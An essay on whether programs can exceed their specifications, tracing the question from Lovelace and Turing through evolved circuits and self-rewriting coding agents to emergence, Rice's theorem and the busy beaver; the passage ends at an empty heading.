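# Whether a program can exceed its specification, and how to tell new output from recombination

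## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Whether a computer program can do more than its makers built it to do is one of the oldest questions in computing. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, answered it in 1843 for a machine that its inventor never finished. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, disputed her answer in 1950. People have since asked the same question about programs that play games and about large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece. Language models produce proofs, recipes and computer code that no programmer typed in, and people who see this often conclude that a program can do more than it was built to do.

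The everyday claim is that a system has gone beyond its firmware because it produced a procedure that nobody scripted. A procedure is a method that works on many inputs, such as a way of sorting any list of names, as opposed to one sorted list. The claim's premise, that the output does not appear in the code, is easy to confuse with its conclusion, that the system exceeded its specification. "Specification" loosely means whatever determines what the system does, but people use the word for several different things, and the claim changes with each. The premise is usually true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, whose code does not contain the product of 4,817 and 392.

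### What a system has before it starts

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. Source code is those instructions as programmers wrote them, in a notation people can read. Firmware is a program that a manufacturer stores permanently in a device, such as the one that controls when a washing machine fills and spins. Programmers write firmware as source code too, but the device normally holds a translation into the numerical codes its processor runs.

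Neither word covers much of what matters in a language model. Its source code mostly describes arithmetic that turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by a great many other numbers, adds up the results, and uses them to pick the next piece of text. A training program sets those other numbers, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model's predictions better fit a large body of examples, the training data. Programmers write the rule for adjusting the weights and choose the data, but they don't write the weights themselves. What the model can do with French grammar or chess openings therefore depends on the weights, and the source code contains nothing about either subject. The claim "nobody scripted it" is true of everything the model writes, including the sentence that Paris is the capital of France.

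A judge needs to compare a program's output with its starting state, which is everything in place before a run begins. The starting state includes the code, the weights, any instructions the operator places before the user's question, memory files (notes the system kept from earlier sessions), tools such as a search engine, and the random seed (a number from which the program computes its random-looking choices). Small items on this list can matter as much as large ones, since a system with web access may have read a procedure a minute before printing it.

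### A letter that nobody wrote

In 1952 the British programmer Christopher Strachey wrote a program that made the computer at Manchester University type love letters. One opens with "Darling Sweetheart" and continues, "You are my avid fellow feeling. My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish." The signature is M.U.C., for Manchester University Computer. The machine could type about one letter a minute for hours without repeating itself.

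The scheme behind the letters is tiny. The program picks two words for the salutation, writes five sentences and adds a closing. For each sentence it chooses at random between two patterns:

- You are my *adjective* *noun*.
- My *adjective* *noun* *adverb* *verb* your *adjective* *noun*.

The program then fills the blanks at random from lists, sometimes leaving out an adjective or an adverb. Most of the words came from Roget's Thesaurus. In an article that the Poetry Foundation quotes, Strachey admitted that "very little thought went into its devising". A modern re-creation, *Christopher Strachey "Loveletters" (1952)*, has 17 adverbs, from "affectionately" to "wistfully", and 18 verbs, including "pants for" and "woos". Its nouns include "rapture" and "little liking".

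Columbia University Libraries put the vocabulary at about 70 words and the number of possible letters at around 300 billion. The second figure looks far too low for whole letters and seems to count pairs of sentences. Suppose that, besides its 17 adverbs and 18 verbs, the vocabulary has 17 adjectives and 18 nouns. The short pattern uses one adjective and one noun, so it gives 17 × 18 = 306 sentences. The long pattern uses two adjective-noun pairs and one adverb-verb pair, so it gives 306³, or about 28.7 million. A short sentence followed by a long one gives about 9 billion combinations, and longer word lists would raise that to the published number. Five sentences, each in either pattern, give about 2 × 10^37 letters, not counting the salutations. The Manchester machine would have needed some 570,000 years to type even 300 billion letters.

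The code stores none of these letters. *Implementations of early and well-known poetry generators*, which rebuilds the program in a modern language, stores the vocabulary as plain lists, with entries such as "longs for" and "lusts after". The program selects from these lists at random. The original used a random number generator of Turing's, according to WBS's *M.U.C. Love Letter Generator*, and the same random numbers would produce the same letter again.

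The premise of the everyday claim therefore holds for practically every letter the program typed, but the conclusion does not follow, because Strachey built the program to print letters he had not written. It had two sentence patterns and could never produce a sentence on a third. Each letter was also a single output, and after each run the program still had only the procedure it started with, which was filling blanks.

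### Where the method comes from

Lovelace had seen most of this a century earlier. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, controlled by punched cards, that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She translated an article about it by the Italian mathematician Luigi Menabrea and added long notes, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. She opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. People first overrate a new thing, she wrote, and then undervalue it when they find they had expected too much. In the famous lines that follow, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

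The rest of the note gets less attention. In it Lovelace worked out how the engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. She derived a formula that gives each number from the ones before it. For the case in her table, where n = 4, it reads

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + A₅B₅ + B₇

where the As depend only on n and the Bs are Bernoulli numbers in her numbering. The engine starts from six data (1, 2, n, B₁, B₃ and B₅), works out the As, and is left with B₇, which comes to −1/30. Raise n by one, feed B₇ back in, and the next number follows, and so on without end. The cards carry the operations. They do not carry B₇.

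Note F makes the general point that the engine could find the value of a formula nobody had ever worked out, so long as somebody knew which operations to perform and in what order. Of about 295 published coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, 14 differed in sign from one astronomer's calculation to another's, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to remove the errors of computation. She also imagined inventing formulae arbitrarily and having the engine evaluate them, to get numbers nobody would have thought of asking for, though she classed this as "philosophical amusement".

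Lovelace therefore granted that the engine would deliver results that nobody had known. What she denied was that it would supply the method. Strachey's letters are no challenge to her at all, whereas a machine that came up with a new procedure might be. *The Lovelace Effect*, *The Lovelace Effect*'s study of why people see creativity in machines, adds that she was writing about this one engine, and that the "Lovelace objection" to computers in general is a later reading. (Her name is also on the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine's designers can explain how it produced its output.)

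### Turing's two replies

The later reading owes most of its influence to Turing (1950). He accepted that the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality. But he argued that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other step-by-step machine. If any such machine could originate something, the engine could too.

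Turing then took up two variants of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine never does anything "really new". He responded by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they were taught. He thought the second variant, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", was better, and replied that machines surprised him often. He explained that he worked in a hurry. He would guess at a voltage, forget that he had guessed, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought the objection came from a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, which is to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

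Turing was right about the mistake, but his reply does not answer Lovelace's claim. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, points out in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) that Lovelace never mentions surprise. Surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for originality. A rainbow can surprise someone without having originated anything, and a friend's new theorem may be original and surprise nobody who knows the friend. In a 1951 radio broadcast that Delacroix quotes, Turing went further and said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something when its program led to an interesting result "which we had not anticipated". That makes originality depend on what the audience failed to foresee.

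Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains an example of the difficulty. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the program's answer to a new number. Presumably nobody could, but Turing had written the whole program himself.

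Delacroix's positive account is harder to accept in full. She separates trivial surprises, which only expose a gap in someone's calculation, from surprises that make people revise how they understand something, such as move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move overturned strategic assumptions that experts shared, but in her view it originated nothing, because it was one legal move among many and the experts did the reinterpreting. For her, originating something requires an effort to challenge shared expectations while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them. But a human champion's best move is also one legal move among many, so on her account only the player's effort at interpretation separates the two cases. Someone judging whether a procedure is new does not need to settle whether the player made that effort. Her negative point, that surprise depends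 on what the observer expected, holds either way.

Turing's better reply, at the end of the paper, addresses Lovelace's objection because it concerns where a machine's method comes from. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then teaching it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. He saw that this sounds paradoxical, since it is unclear how learning could change rules that already describe completely how the machine will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes other rules "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". In present-day terms, the fixed rules are the source code, including the training code, and the changeable ones are the weights. Turing added that a teacher will often be largely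 ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, and that the idea that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do therefore "appears strange".

### Checkers and the meaning of "put in"

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

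Wiener's main evidence was a type of checkers program developed at IBM. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move on a few factors, such as pieces gained or lost and mobility, multiplies each factor by a weight the programmer chose, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses and draws, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He saw originality in their tactics and even in the weighting.

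Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer set.

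Samuel and Wiener hardly disagree about what happened inside the machine. Samuel had put in the factors and the rule for revising their weights, but he could not have put in the final weights because he did not play that well. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions and the record of play, then Samuel is right, but he would be right about any program that ran without a fault, and no result at the checkerboard could count against him. Wiener's evidence is also weak, because a program that beats its programmer shows the limits of his play, not of the instructions. The instructions still limited the programs in the endgame, where Wiener found them clumsy. The programs used one strategy throughout the game, and revising the weights did not give them a separate one for a nearly empty board.

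Samuel's answer does not resolve a practical worry of Wiener's. Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would no longer help.

Anyone judging a modern version of the claim should first ask which specification the system is supposed to have exceeded, and then whether the output merely follows from known rules in a way nobody had worked out. Next, they should settle what "new" means and what body of material the output is being compared with. The questions after that are factual: what the starting state contained, whether the output already existed somewhere, whether it is built wholly from known parts joined in known ways, and whether training added a procedure the system lacked. They should ask last whether the supposed discovery is correct and how much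 it matters.

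## Which specification is said to be exceeded

The specification that a program is said to exceed may be its code as it runs on a machine, a formal statement of what it must do, the data that trained it, or what its designers wanted and expected. No program can exceed its code and its machine. Ordinary programs go beyond formal specifications, training data and expectations every day, so an example of this proves much less than it seems to.

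### The code and the machine

A processor carries out each instruction in a fixed way. The state of the machine after a step therefore depends only on its state before the step and on anything that arrives from outside. Follow the steps from the beginning, and the output depends on two things:

output = F(starting state, later input)

Later input is everything that reaches the program once it is running, such as a user's question, a web page or the time on the system clock. An output could exceed both the program and its later input only if some step came from neither, and a processor has no such steps. Even a fault counts as input. If a stray particle flips a bit of memory, for example, the change came from outside the program. This does not mean that anyone could have predicted the output.

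Random choices fit the same scheme. A random seed is part of the starting state. Some programs take random bits from physical noise instead, and those bits count as later input. An engineer who records them can feed them back in and reproduce the run.

The output of large language models varies for a less obvious reason. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues explain in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that the processors running these models do many sums in parallel, in an order that can differ from run to run. The network can amplify a tiny difference until it produces a different word, even with the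 same prompt and seed.

The order of the sums is one more input, and an engineer can fix it, though the program then runs somewhat slower. Karelin and colleagues suggest that variation in the order may be a basis for genuinely novel behaviour. Their evidence is mainly that this variation has coincided with recent gains in performance. That is weak evidence, because larger models also run on more processors, which makes the order harder to control. They also propose that randomness has no constructive role if removing it leaves the system's behaviour unaffected, which is a good test. Researchers could apply it by running one model with the order fixed and with the order free, and checking whether the fixed version is worse at anything. Karelin and colleagues report no such comparison.

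### A circuit that used more than its diagram

The argument only works if the starting state includes everything that matters, and it is easy to leave something out. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip in which bits stored in on-chip memory set each logic cell's function and connections. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It was limited to a corner of 10 × 10 cells and had no clock or outside components to time the signal. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of either tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond or more.

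A string of 1,800 bits describes one configuration of the corner of the chip. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the output voltage. It then copied the best string and bred 49 others, mostly from the higher scorers, by splicing strings together and flipping an occasional bit. None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability. By about generation 4,100, the best one switched cleanly between the two voltages. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

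To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at a constant output, one after another, and left each one frozen if the circuit still performed. He counted 32 cells in the working circuit. Some of the cells he could not freeze had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these made the circuit perform much worse, although no neighbouring cell took its result as an input. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not determine the mechanism.

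The circuit also depended on temperature, since it could time the tones only against the natural behaviour of its own parts. It had evolved at around 31 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. Loading the same bits into another region of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%.

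The circuit exceeded the digital description of the chip, in which every cell computes a logical function and affects only the cells wired to it. Human designers use only arrangements for which that description holds, but Thompson deliberately did not limit the evolving circuits in this way. The circuit did not exceed the physics of the chip, because its output follows from the tone and a starting state that includes the particular piece of silicon, its temperature and its power supply.

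This can look like cheating, because anyone can defend the argument by adding each newly discovered influence to the list of inputs. To prevent that, an investigator can write the list first, hold everything on it constant and run the system again. If the output changes, the list is missing an input. A list containing only Thompson's 1,800 bits would have failed this test, because the output changed when he opened the windows.

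### What a formal specification permits

A formal specification is a relation, meaning a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for input x. A program P is correct if (x, P(x)) is in the set for every input x that the specification covers. Correctness does not depend on how P finds its output, and a specification often permits several outputs for the same input.

A specification for sorting might require only that no item in the output be larger than the item after it. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a program that meets this specification can return 1, 3, 3, but it can also return the single number 7 or an empty list, which has no items out of order. A program that always returns an empty list is therefore correct by this specification, though useless. The usual fix is to also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, which makes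 1, 3, 3 the only permitted output.

The specification can leave some choices open even after the repair. If a program must sort people by age and two of them are 40, it may put those two in either order. Returning the list unsorted would still violate the specification. A program that always keeps the two in their original order does more than the specification requires, and in that sense exceeds it. So does a program that also handles inputs the specification never covered, such as a list with some ages missing.

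A program can therefore easily exceed a formal specification. Any program that reliably gives one answer where several would do meets a stricter specification than the one its author wrote. Strachey's love-letter program used the freedom its specification allowed, since his scheme permitted an enormous number of letters and each one the machine typed was among them. A system that passes a set of tests by a method nobody had thought of is usually also working within its specification, because the tests left the method open.

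Thompson's scoring rule had a gap and also left some freedom. It rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Because his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, a circuit that only passed its input to its output would have earned a small score. Evolution could not get past these useless circuits, which were comparable to the empty list, until he adjusted the formula to give them zero. The formula also ignored the sign of the difference, so the output could be higher for either tone. Around generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the low tone, and by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone and high for the other. Nobody would say that this switch exceeded the specification.

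### What a learned system was given

A neural network's source code is a poor baseline for judging its output, because almost none of that output, whether brilliant or clichéd, appears in the code.

The training data seem a better candidate, because they are examples of what the system should produce, but they don't determine its output for new inputs. Suppose the data are three points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the program must give the value at x = 10. A program that fits a straight line gives 20. A program that fits the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also matches all three points, but gives 524. Neither number appears in the data or in either program's code. The data and the choice of curve together determine the answer.

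A language model is a much larger case of the same thing. The network's design and the training rule affect how it continues a text that was not among its examples. A model can certainly produce something outside its training data, and it would be of little use otherwise. Even a straight line through three points goes outside its data in this sense. Showing that an output is far from everything in the data is much harder and requires searching the data.

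A fair baseline also has to include the program's instructions and tools. Suppose an assistant prints a clever procedure for cleaning a coffee machine. The procedure is not in the source code, but the training data may contain hundreds like it, the operator's instructions may have included the manufacturer's manual, and a search tool may have found the steps on a forum. Someone who checks only the source code will call the procedure unscripted, even though it may appear word for word in one of the other sources.

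### What the designers wanted and what they expected

In everyday speech, what a program was "built to do" usually means what its makers had in mind, without separating what they wanted from what they expected. The person who wrote the weak sorting specification wanted a sorted copy of the list, but a program that returns an empty list also meets the specification. Such a program follows its instructions, which failed to express what the person wanted, though people sometimes describe these cases as a system going beyond its instructions.

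Designers' intentions can also be very general. Samuel wanted a checkers program that would improve, so the weights it found fit his intention, even though he could not have said what they would be. Thompson wanted evolution to make free use of whatever the silicon could do, and it did. A method that nobody foresaw may be well within such an intention.

Expectations are easier to exceed. Many people had thought Thompson's task impossible on 100 cells without a clock. His result shows that they underestimated what such a chip can do, but not that the circuit escaped anything that determined its behaviour. The circuit also fell short of what an engineer would want, because a useful part has to work on any chip of its type and over a wide range of temperatures. Thompson planned to achieve this by scoring each configuration on about ten chips held at different temperatures, which would put more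 of what an engineer wants into the specification.

### Programs that write programs

The argument so far has covered programs whose code stays the same throughout the run. It may seem not to apply to a program that writes other programs or rewrites itself.

A program can do things it was not specifically written to do without exceeding its specification. Turing's universal machine, for example, mimics another machine by reading a description of it as input. Similarly, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, can produce a chess program although it cannot play chess. It can even compile its own improved successor, and its developers will never see most of what it produces. Nobody thinks it has exceeded its specification, because the specification requires only a translation that behaves as the source code says it should.

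Self-modification adds a loop. Write p₀ for the first version of a program and U for the process that produces each version from the one before:

pₜ₊₁ = U(pₜ, inputₜ)

The eightieth version then depends on p₀, U and all the inputs along the way. Its output may well be absent from the first version's code, and people who say that a self-modifying program has exceeded its code are usually comparing the later version's output with the first version's code. The eightieth version has the same relation to its own code as any other program has to its code. If the program also rewrites part of U, that part counts as part of the version, and whatever carries out the rewriting takes the place of U.

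### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known recent example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its prompts and tools and controls the order of its work. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

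After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Both figures come from samples of at most 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of such models. That alone doesn't explain the gain, because the first and best agents used the same model.

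The changes were practical. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view chosen lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. To see whether self-modification mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, so the code the system wrote for itself did contribute to the later improvements.

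However, the weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for adding agents to the archive and choosing parents from it never changed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the original system also relied on a fixed, handwritten step that turned each log into an instruction for the next change. The prompt for this step, which the paper reproduces, contains the agent's code, a log of its attempt, the results of the benchmark's private tests, and a request for one improvement to the agent's general ability. It gives "better or new tools usable across any repository" as an example. Much of what the system went on to build was better tools, including a new editing tool, so its designers had asked for that kind of improvement even though they did not write the tool into the first version.

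Zhang, Hu and colleagues also point out that their system has the potential to build any computable machine, because it edits Python, which can express any computable program. But a program that typed random characters into a Python file would have the same potential. The programs the system actually produces depend on what the model proposes and which proposals pass the tests.

### What stays fixed in later systems

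Several systems from 2026 let the program change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left alone.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model, handwritten instruction step, choice of parents, benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The agent, and the code that proposes changes to it | Model, tasks and scoring, number of rounds, choice of parents in the main experiments |
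| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent, the code that proposes changes, and the graders that guide the search | Model, scoring and control software, labelled data for testing the graders |
| ELITE | The agent's code | Model, predefined checks that the code runs |

In the Hyperagents experiments, the system's score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The score stayed at 0.0 when the original agent had to make every change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The underlying model may have been able to judge papers all along, so the higher score may not reflect a new ability. The researchers also acknowledge that every system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware and its objective.

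*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator can also change. The system improves a coding agent alongside a reviewer that grades the agent's work. At set points a new reviewer can replace the old one, but only if it does better on a fixed collection of software changes that people had accepted or rejected. This collection, rather than the reviewer, is the fixed standard. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. A search with fixed evaluators reached 75.0%, and the same model in a standard scaffold, at the same low reasoning effort, passed 68.8%.

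*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves itself without using task scores. ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent. A language model then reads the code, chooses the changes it judges would work well together and writes them into one descendant. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the 86.7% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached in the same comparison. Performance collapsed without the simple checks that the code was valid. "Evaluation-free" slightly overstates the case, since the language model still evaluates the code to select changes, using weights that the system cannot alter.

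It is harder to say how much the fixed model limits these systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the best agent from their SWE-bench run with other models. The rewritten scaffold raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier self-rewriting program, STOP, whose average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. But *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating frozen weights as proof that what an agent can reach is also fixed. The weights probably set an upper limit, but a new tool can let an agent find solutions it would never have found with the old scaffold.

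Some of the gains may also come from using more computation. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison in which automatically rewritten scaffolds did not consistently beat letting the model use more computation on each problem, when both had the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's own improvements included making repeated attempts and having a model choose the best, which uses more computation and which a programmer could have added by hand.

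## Emergent behaviour and consequences of the rules

An output can follow strictly from a program's rules even though nobody could find it by reading them. A well-known example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Nobody plays it in the usual sense. Someone sets up a starting pattern on an unlimited grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead, and the rules determine everything after that. All the cells change at once, and each cell's next state depends only on its present state and its eight neighbours:

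- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The five live cells (#) at step 0 below form a pattern called a glider.

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
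....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In a glider, two cells die at each step, two come alive and three stay alive. After four steps the original shape reappears one square lower and one square further right, and it keeps travelling this way until it meets something. The rules contain nothing about gliders, shapes or movement, and no cell ever moves. Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the glider while following the growth of another pattern, but anyone with squared paper can check that the three rules produce it.

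In the Game of Life, the future of a lone glider can be predicted without running the game. Every four steps it returns to its original shape, one square down and one across, so after four million steps it will be a million squares down and a million across. Crowded boards are much harder to predict, because gliders collide and leave debris or more gliders. No general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

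### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the usual definition of weak emergence in 1997. *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) quotes it and a later version. In the 1997 definition, a large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the system's small parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". In the 2010 version, the small-scale facts explain the feature, but only in a way that nobody can compress. The fate of a crowded board may well meet both definitions. A lone glider's position after four million steps meets neither, because you can find it by simulating four steps and multiplying.

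In *Strong and Weak Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about that level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Because that claim is about experience, someone can judge whether a printed procedure went beyond a program's rules without settling it.

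To show strong emergence in a program's output, an investigator would have to record the starting state and every later input, work through the instructions on a second machine, and get a different output. The difference would have to remain after a search for hardware faults and unrecorded influences. No such evidence is known for any program. Two runs of a language model can differ because numbers were added in a different order, and Thompson's evolved circuit changed its behaviour with the temperature of the room. Failure to predict an output is not evidence of strong emergence, because weak emergence leads to the same failure.

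In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), the legal scholar Daria Kim applies the distinction to neural networks and argues that a trained network's ability to make predictions is weakly emergent. A single artificial neuron lacks this ability, much as a single brick gives no shelter. But each layer turns its input numbers into output numbers by fixed operations, and the next layer starts from those, so nothing at a higher level has to act on the network. She adds that calling a network a "black box" means that people have little insight into how the numbers relate to meaning.

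This is a good argument against strong emergence. Kim also says that the parts and their interactions "exhaustively" explain the whole, but this is true only in the sense that they determine it. A list of a billion multiplications determines an answer about French grammar without explaining why the network gets the subjunctive right. It is also unclear whether networks meet Bedau's condition, since engineers can often train a smaller network to imitate a larger one closely, and the smaller network can then approximate the larger one's output with less computation.

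### Whether there is a shortcut

Weak emergence therefore depends on whether a shortcut exists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut, and called such systems computationally irreducible. The idea is hard to state exactly, because "no shortcut" might mean that no method is faster, or that every method has to go through the same intermediate stages.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) defines computational irreducibility formally. Let f(n) be the result after n steps. Then f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it must, for infinitely many n, go through f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1), or through values near them. Let T(n) be the time the fastest program takes to reach f(n). A value is near the required one if a program can convert it into the required one in time at most proportional to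 T(n)/n, which is roughly the average time for a single step. If the condition holds for every n, f is strongly irreducible.

Two familiar functions show how a process can fail the test. A program could compute 3¹⁶ by multiplying by 3 fifteen times, but squaring four times gives 3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and 3¹⁶ and skips the powers in between. The factorial n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, may need about n multiplications, but a program can do them in any order, so it need not compute the smaller factorials.

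The definition includes "infinitely many n" because of functions such as one whose values are f(1), 1, f(2), 1, f(3), 1 and so on, where f is strongly irreducible. Half of these values are trivial to find, but the function still seems irreducible.

One of Zwirn's candidates for irreducibility uses the Game of Life. If all starting patterns are numbered, f(n) is how many of the first n are still alive after n steps. Running the patterns seems to be the only way to find f(n), but Zwirn admits that proving any candidate irreducible was still an open problem. Another candidate is Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life that can carry out any computation.

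Zwirn also suggests that gliders look emergent because the rules of the game may be irreducible. The glider is a poor example of this, because it is one of the most predictable things on the board. Work he cites by Israeli and Goldenfeld fits the glider better. They found that some automata (systems of cells like Conway's) that look irreducible still have large-scale properties that people can predict by ignoring the fine detail. Calling a language model computationally irreducible is therefore a conjecture, and a shortcut for predicting a particular feature may exist even if there is none for predicting every digit of the output.

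### What reading the code cannot settle

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what a program can determine by examining another program's code. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single program can take the code of any given program and always decide correctly whether it has that property.

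The proof uses Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when given x. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker for the property "prints the word *glider* for at least one input". For any P and x, one can build a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x without printing anything, and prints "glider" if that run ends. Q prints the word exactly when P stops, so giving Q's code to the checker would reveal whether P stops. This contradicts Turing's result, so the checker cannot exist.

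The same construction works for other properties if Q ends by behaving like a program that has the property. If a program that runs forever without output has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do, but people can still prove things about particular programs, such as that a one-line program prints "glider". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and running time. A language model limited to a thousand words of output always stops, so anyone can find its answer to a given question by asking. They can't ask every question, because 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. Explaining why language models are opaque therefore often doesn't require Rice's theorem.

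The second result is about one tiny program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. The program has five internal states, A to E, and ten entries that specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, left, C |
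| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, B |
| C | write 1, right, D | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 1, left, D |
| E | write 1, right, stop | write 0, left, A |

The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps when started in state A on a tape of 0s. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, leaving open whether any other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The one that runs longest is called a busy beaver. Each of the ten entries in a machine's table has 24 possible values (two symbols, two directions, and five states or a stop), so there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, tables. Many are equivalent, but a proof has to show that each of the rest either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof in 2024, confirming that Marxen and Buntrock's machine is the five-state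 busy beaver.

It would be natural to conclude that nobody can know what this table does without going through 47 million steps. But there is a shortcut, which the mathematician Pascal Michel described in the 1990s. From time to time the head is in state A on the 0 just left of an unbroken row of n ones. What happens next depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

- If n = 3k, the row grows to 5k + 6 ones.
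- If n = 3k + 1, it grows to 5k + 9 ones.
- If n = 3k + 2, the machine soon stops.

The blank tape counts as n = 0. The row then grows to 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on, reaching 12,284 ones after fourteen jumps. The machine stops there because 12,284 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Formulas also give the number of steps in each jump, and these add up to exactly 47,176,870. Someone with a pocket calculator can work all this out in a few minutes. The formulas aren't visible in the machine's table and took work to find, but they make the simulation unnecessary. The fact that a behaviour is hard to read off the rules is therefore weak evidence that it can only be derived by simulation.

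### Emergent for whom

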